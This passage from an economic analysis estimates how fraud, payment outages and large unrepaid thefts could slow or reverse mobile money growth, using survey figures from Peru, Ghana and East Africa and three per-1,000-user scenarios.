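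The Peruvian boom could have absorbed such a loss because people were starting to use digital payments for small purchases. The number of digital payments rose 47 percent but their value rose only 11 percent, so the average payment shrank by about a quarter. New users were also arriving. *Inclusión financiera* (2025), a presentation by Peru's banking association, Asbanc, reports that the share of people in the financial system rose from 40.3 percent in 2019 to 66.4 percent in 2024, partly because the survey began counting digital wallets in 2024.

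Another explanation is that users have no good alternative. This fits workers whose employers pay them by phone, but most people still use some cash. The New Statesman cites a finding by the AfricaNenda Foundation, which promotes instant payment systems in Africa, that 55 percent of users still paid in cash for about half their transactions. These users can shift a few more purchases to cash without giving up their digital wallets. A lack of alternatives may therefore explain why few people quit, but it does little to stop them from using their wallets less.

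Each user also has a reason to keep using digital finance as long as the people around her do. This network effect protects well against scams, which reach people one at a time, but poorly against shocks that reach everyone at once. Suppose a market trader has 20 regular customers, 12 of whom pay by phone. If scams frighten one of the 12 into using cash each year, she has little reason to change. But if eight switch to cash in the same week, she may stop accepting phone payments, and the other four would then have to use cash too.

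Having little to lose is a less convincing explanation for why people stay. Poor users lose small sums, but the typical loss in Uganda was almost a quarter of the typical household's monthly income, and few victims there said they had stopped using the service. Balances are not always tiny either. Ghana's wallets held an average of about GH¢1,500 ($130) per active account, though the typical user probably holds much less.

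New users and network effects therefore seem to explain more than small balances do. Neither guarantees that growth would survive a bigger shock, and network effects could make one worse.

Fraud may already be holding back growth in some places. According to TechMoran's *Mobile Money Transactions Hit $2 Trillion in 2025 As Usage Surges*, the GSMA's report cites fraud and transaction taxes as reasons people in some markets do not use their accounts regularly.

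### What Peru's exit rate implies

In the Peruvian survey, 11 percent of one group of users stopped using digital finance. CGAP cites this as evidence of a real risk of "serious setbacks for financial inclusion." The size of that risk depends on which group the 11 percent describes. The survey covered 1,007 people, so the effect is easy to calculate per 1,000 users.

| Whom the 11% describes | Number per 1,000 users | Exits now | Exits if everyone were in that group | Extra exits |
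|---|---|---|---|---|
| Users who lost money to fraud | 99 | 11 | 110 | 99 |
| All users who encountered fraud | 470 | 52 | 110 | 58 |
| Users who had any of several problems, if that was everyone | 1,000 | 110 | 110 | 0 |

If the exit rate stays at 11 percent, exits cannot exceed 110 per 1,000 users a year, however many attacks there are. In the first two rows, exits could still rise by 58 to 99. The third row is the extreme version of the reading in CGAP's working paper, where the group also includes people who had problems other than fraud. Some of the 110 would then have left because of those other problems, and more fraud might add few exits because most users already have some reason to leave.

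The second row seems inconsistent with data from East Africa. In Tanzania, 86 percent of users received a fraud attempt in a year. If 11 percent of them quit, the country would lose 95 of every 1,000 users each year, about 30 times as many as the survey there suggests. Surveys of current users miss many people who have left, but probably not enough to explain this gap. Most people who delete a scam message probably keep their wallet. The first row therefore looks like the better guide to the effect of fraud.

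The worst cases matter more in markets where mobile money is growing slowly. Storchi reports that accounts active within 90 days grew 15 percent worldwide in 2025, or 150 per 1,000, so even 99 extra exits per 1,000 would leave the total growing. In Ghana, active accounts grew by only 70 per 1,000 in the year to October 2026. There, 58 extra exits per 1,000 would almost stop growth, and 99 would turn it into a fall of about 3 percent. But reaching 99 would require every user to lose money to fraud every year, ten times the share in Peru.

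The result is similar using exit rates from East Africa, where between 3 and 7 percent of victims who lost money said they had stopped using the service. If every user lost money each year, there would be 26 to 64 more exits per 1,000 users than now, still slightly below Ghana's growth.

These are rough estimates from small numbers. If the 11 percent describes the 99 people who lost money, that is 11 respondents, and the true rate could plausibly be from 6 to 19 percent. At 19 percent, the ceiling would be 190 exits per 1,000. The answers are also self-reported, and the survey covered only Peru, where digital payments were booming. Peruvians who gave up a wallet may have had a bank account to fall back on, which many Ghanaians would lack.

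Far more people cut their use than left. In Peru, 25 percent of the same group cut back. If every user belonged to that group, and those who cut back made a third fewer transactions, the country would lose about 8 percent of its transactions from reduced use and 11 percent from exits. The one-third cut is a guess, because the survey did not measure how much less people used their accounts. The combined loss of 19 percent would be a little less than the 22 percent growth in Ghana's mobile money transactions in the year to October 2026.

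### Three scenarios

The scenarios below follow 1,000 active users for one year. They start from Ghana's net growth of 70 users and assume that fraud causes 11 users to leave, as in the first row of the Peruvian table. That implies 81 new users, after subtracting exits for other reasons.

| Per 1,000 users | Now | A: more scams | B: repeated outages | C: large unrepaid theft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
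| New users | 81 | 73 | 61 | 41 |
| Exits that happen already | 11 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Extra exits | 0 | 11 | 39 | 150 |
| Net change | +70 | +51 | +11 | −120 |

The falls in new users, of 10, 25 and 50 percent, are guesses with little evidence behind them. Uganda's net gain in registered accounts fell by more than 80 percent in the quarter after the Pegasus break-in, but part of that drop may have had other causes. In every scenario the falls in new users account for less of the lost growth than the extra exits do, but their share is still about two-fifths in scenario A and a third in scenario B.

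### Scenario A: more scams

AI doubles the number of users who lose money to fraud, from 99 to 198 per 1,000, and 11 percent of victims still leave. Growth slows from 7 percent to about 5 percent. Because fraud reaches users at different times, their friends and customers mostly stay, and the loss is spread over the year.

The closest precedent is Ghana between 2022 and 2025. Reported fraud cases at payment firms rose 98 percent, according to News Ghana's *PSP Fraud Cases Jump 98% Since 2022, BoG Says*, while active accounts grew from 20.4 million to 26.7 million. Actual fraud may have risen less than reported cases, so Ghana may be a milder test of how fraud affects account use than it appears.

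Under these assumptions, scams alone would stop growth only if about 37 percent of the people who lost money quit, more than three times the Peruvian rate. The scenario would be proved wrong if a study that followed victims found a rate that high, or if active accounts fell across a whole market in a year of heavy fraud and no new tax, long outage or large theft could explain the fall.

### Scenario B: repeated outages

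In one scenario, attackers, or the shutdowns meant to stop them, cut off every user for about a week four times in a year. After each outage, 1 percent of users leave for good. These losses and a 25 percent drop in new users reduce user growth to about 1 percent. Many more people would probably keep their wallets but hold less money in them, which the count of active accounts would not show.

No study has measured the share of users who leave after each outage, which is assumed here to be 1 percent. Uganda is the nearest precedent, and its market kept growing despite election shutdowns and the Pegasus break-in. Those interruptions were mostly years apart, though, and four in one year would give people much less time to regain confidence. If 1.3 percent left after each outage, growth would stop.

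Ghana's figures for early 2027 will be a partial test of scenario B. Because the Bank of Ghana counts an account as active for 90 days after its last use, someone who gave up her wallet in late November 2026 will stay in the count until late February. A small fall would mean little, since MyJoyOnline reported 26 million active accounts in April 2026, 700,000 fewer than in December, without any national disruption. But if the count in March 2027 were no higher than in March 2026, a single disruption would have coincided with the loss of a year's growth, and scenario B would look too mild. If growth stayed near 7 percent after several long outages, the scenario would be too severe. Ghana's wallets kept working under lower limits during the November attacks, so even a good result would not show how people react when wallets themselves fail.

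### Scenario C: a large unrepaid theft

Attackers empty or scramble the balances at a provider that serves 600 of the 1,000 users, and nobody repays the customers for more than a year. A quarter of those customers, 150 people, stop using digital finance. The number of new users falls by half, because people who have never had a digital wallet hear what happened.

The exit rate comes from the study of immigrants to the United States, in which living through a banking crisis lowered the chance of having a checking account by roughly a quarter. The rate for wallet users could be lower, because they need wallets to receive money from relatives, or higher, because the immigrants' figure includes people who lost nothing in the crisis.

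Under these assumptions, the number of active users falls by 12 percent, which in Ghana would be about 3.3 million accounts. If growth then returned to 7 percent a year, the total would take about two more years to regain its old level, leaving the market about three years behind where it would otherwise have been.

Ghana's closure of its small lenders is the closest precedent for the long wait, since some customers went without their savings for 16 months. The Synapse case better matches how customers would lose access, because its records no longer showed who owned what. Neither case affected most of a country's users, and customers in Ghana could still use mobile money, which would have failed in this scenario.

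Prompt repayment could prevent most of the damage. If the provider or the state made customers whole within weeks, so that 3 percent of them left and new users fell by only 10 percent, the market would still grow by more than 4 percent. (Both figures are guesses, but they fit the finding that deposit insurance removed most of the lasting effect of banking crises.)

The scenario would be wrong if most victims moved to other wallets, as Paytm's customers moved to other apps, and the market kept growing even though victims were not repaid. With half as many new users, the market would keep growing only if fewer than 5 percent of the affected customers left it. Switching would be hardest where one provider dominates. If the theft hit 950 of every 1,000 users, as it might at Kenya's largest provider, the scenario's exit rate would shrink the market by about a fifth in a year.
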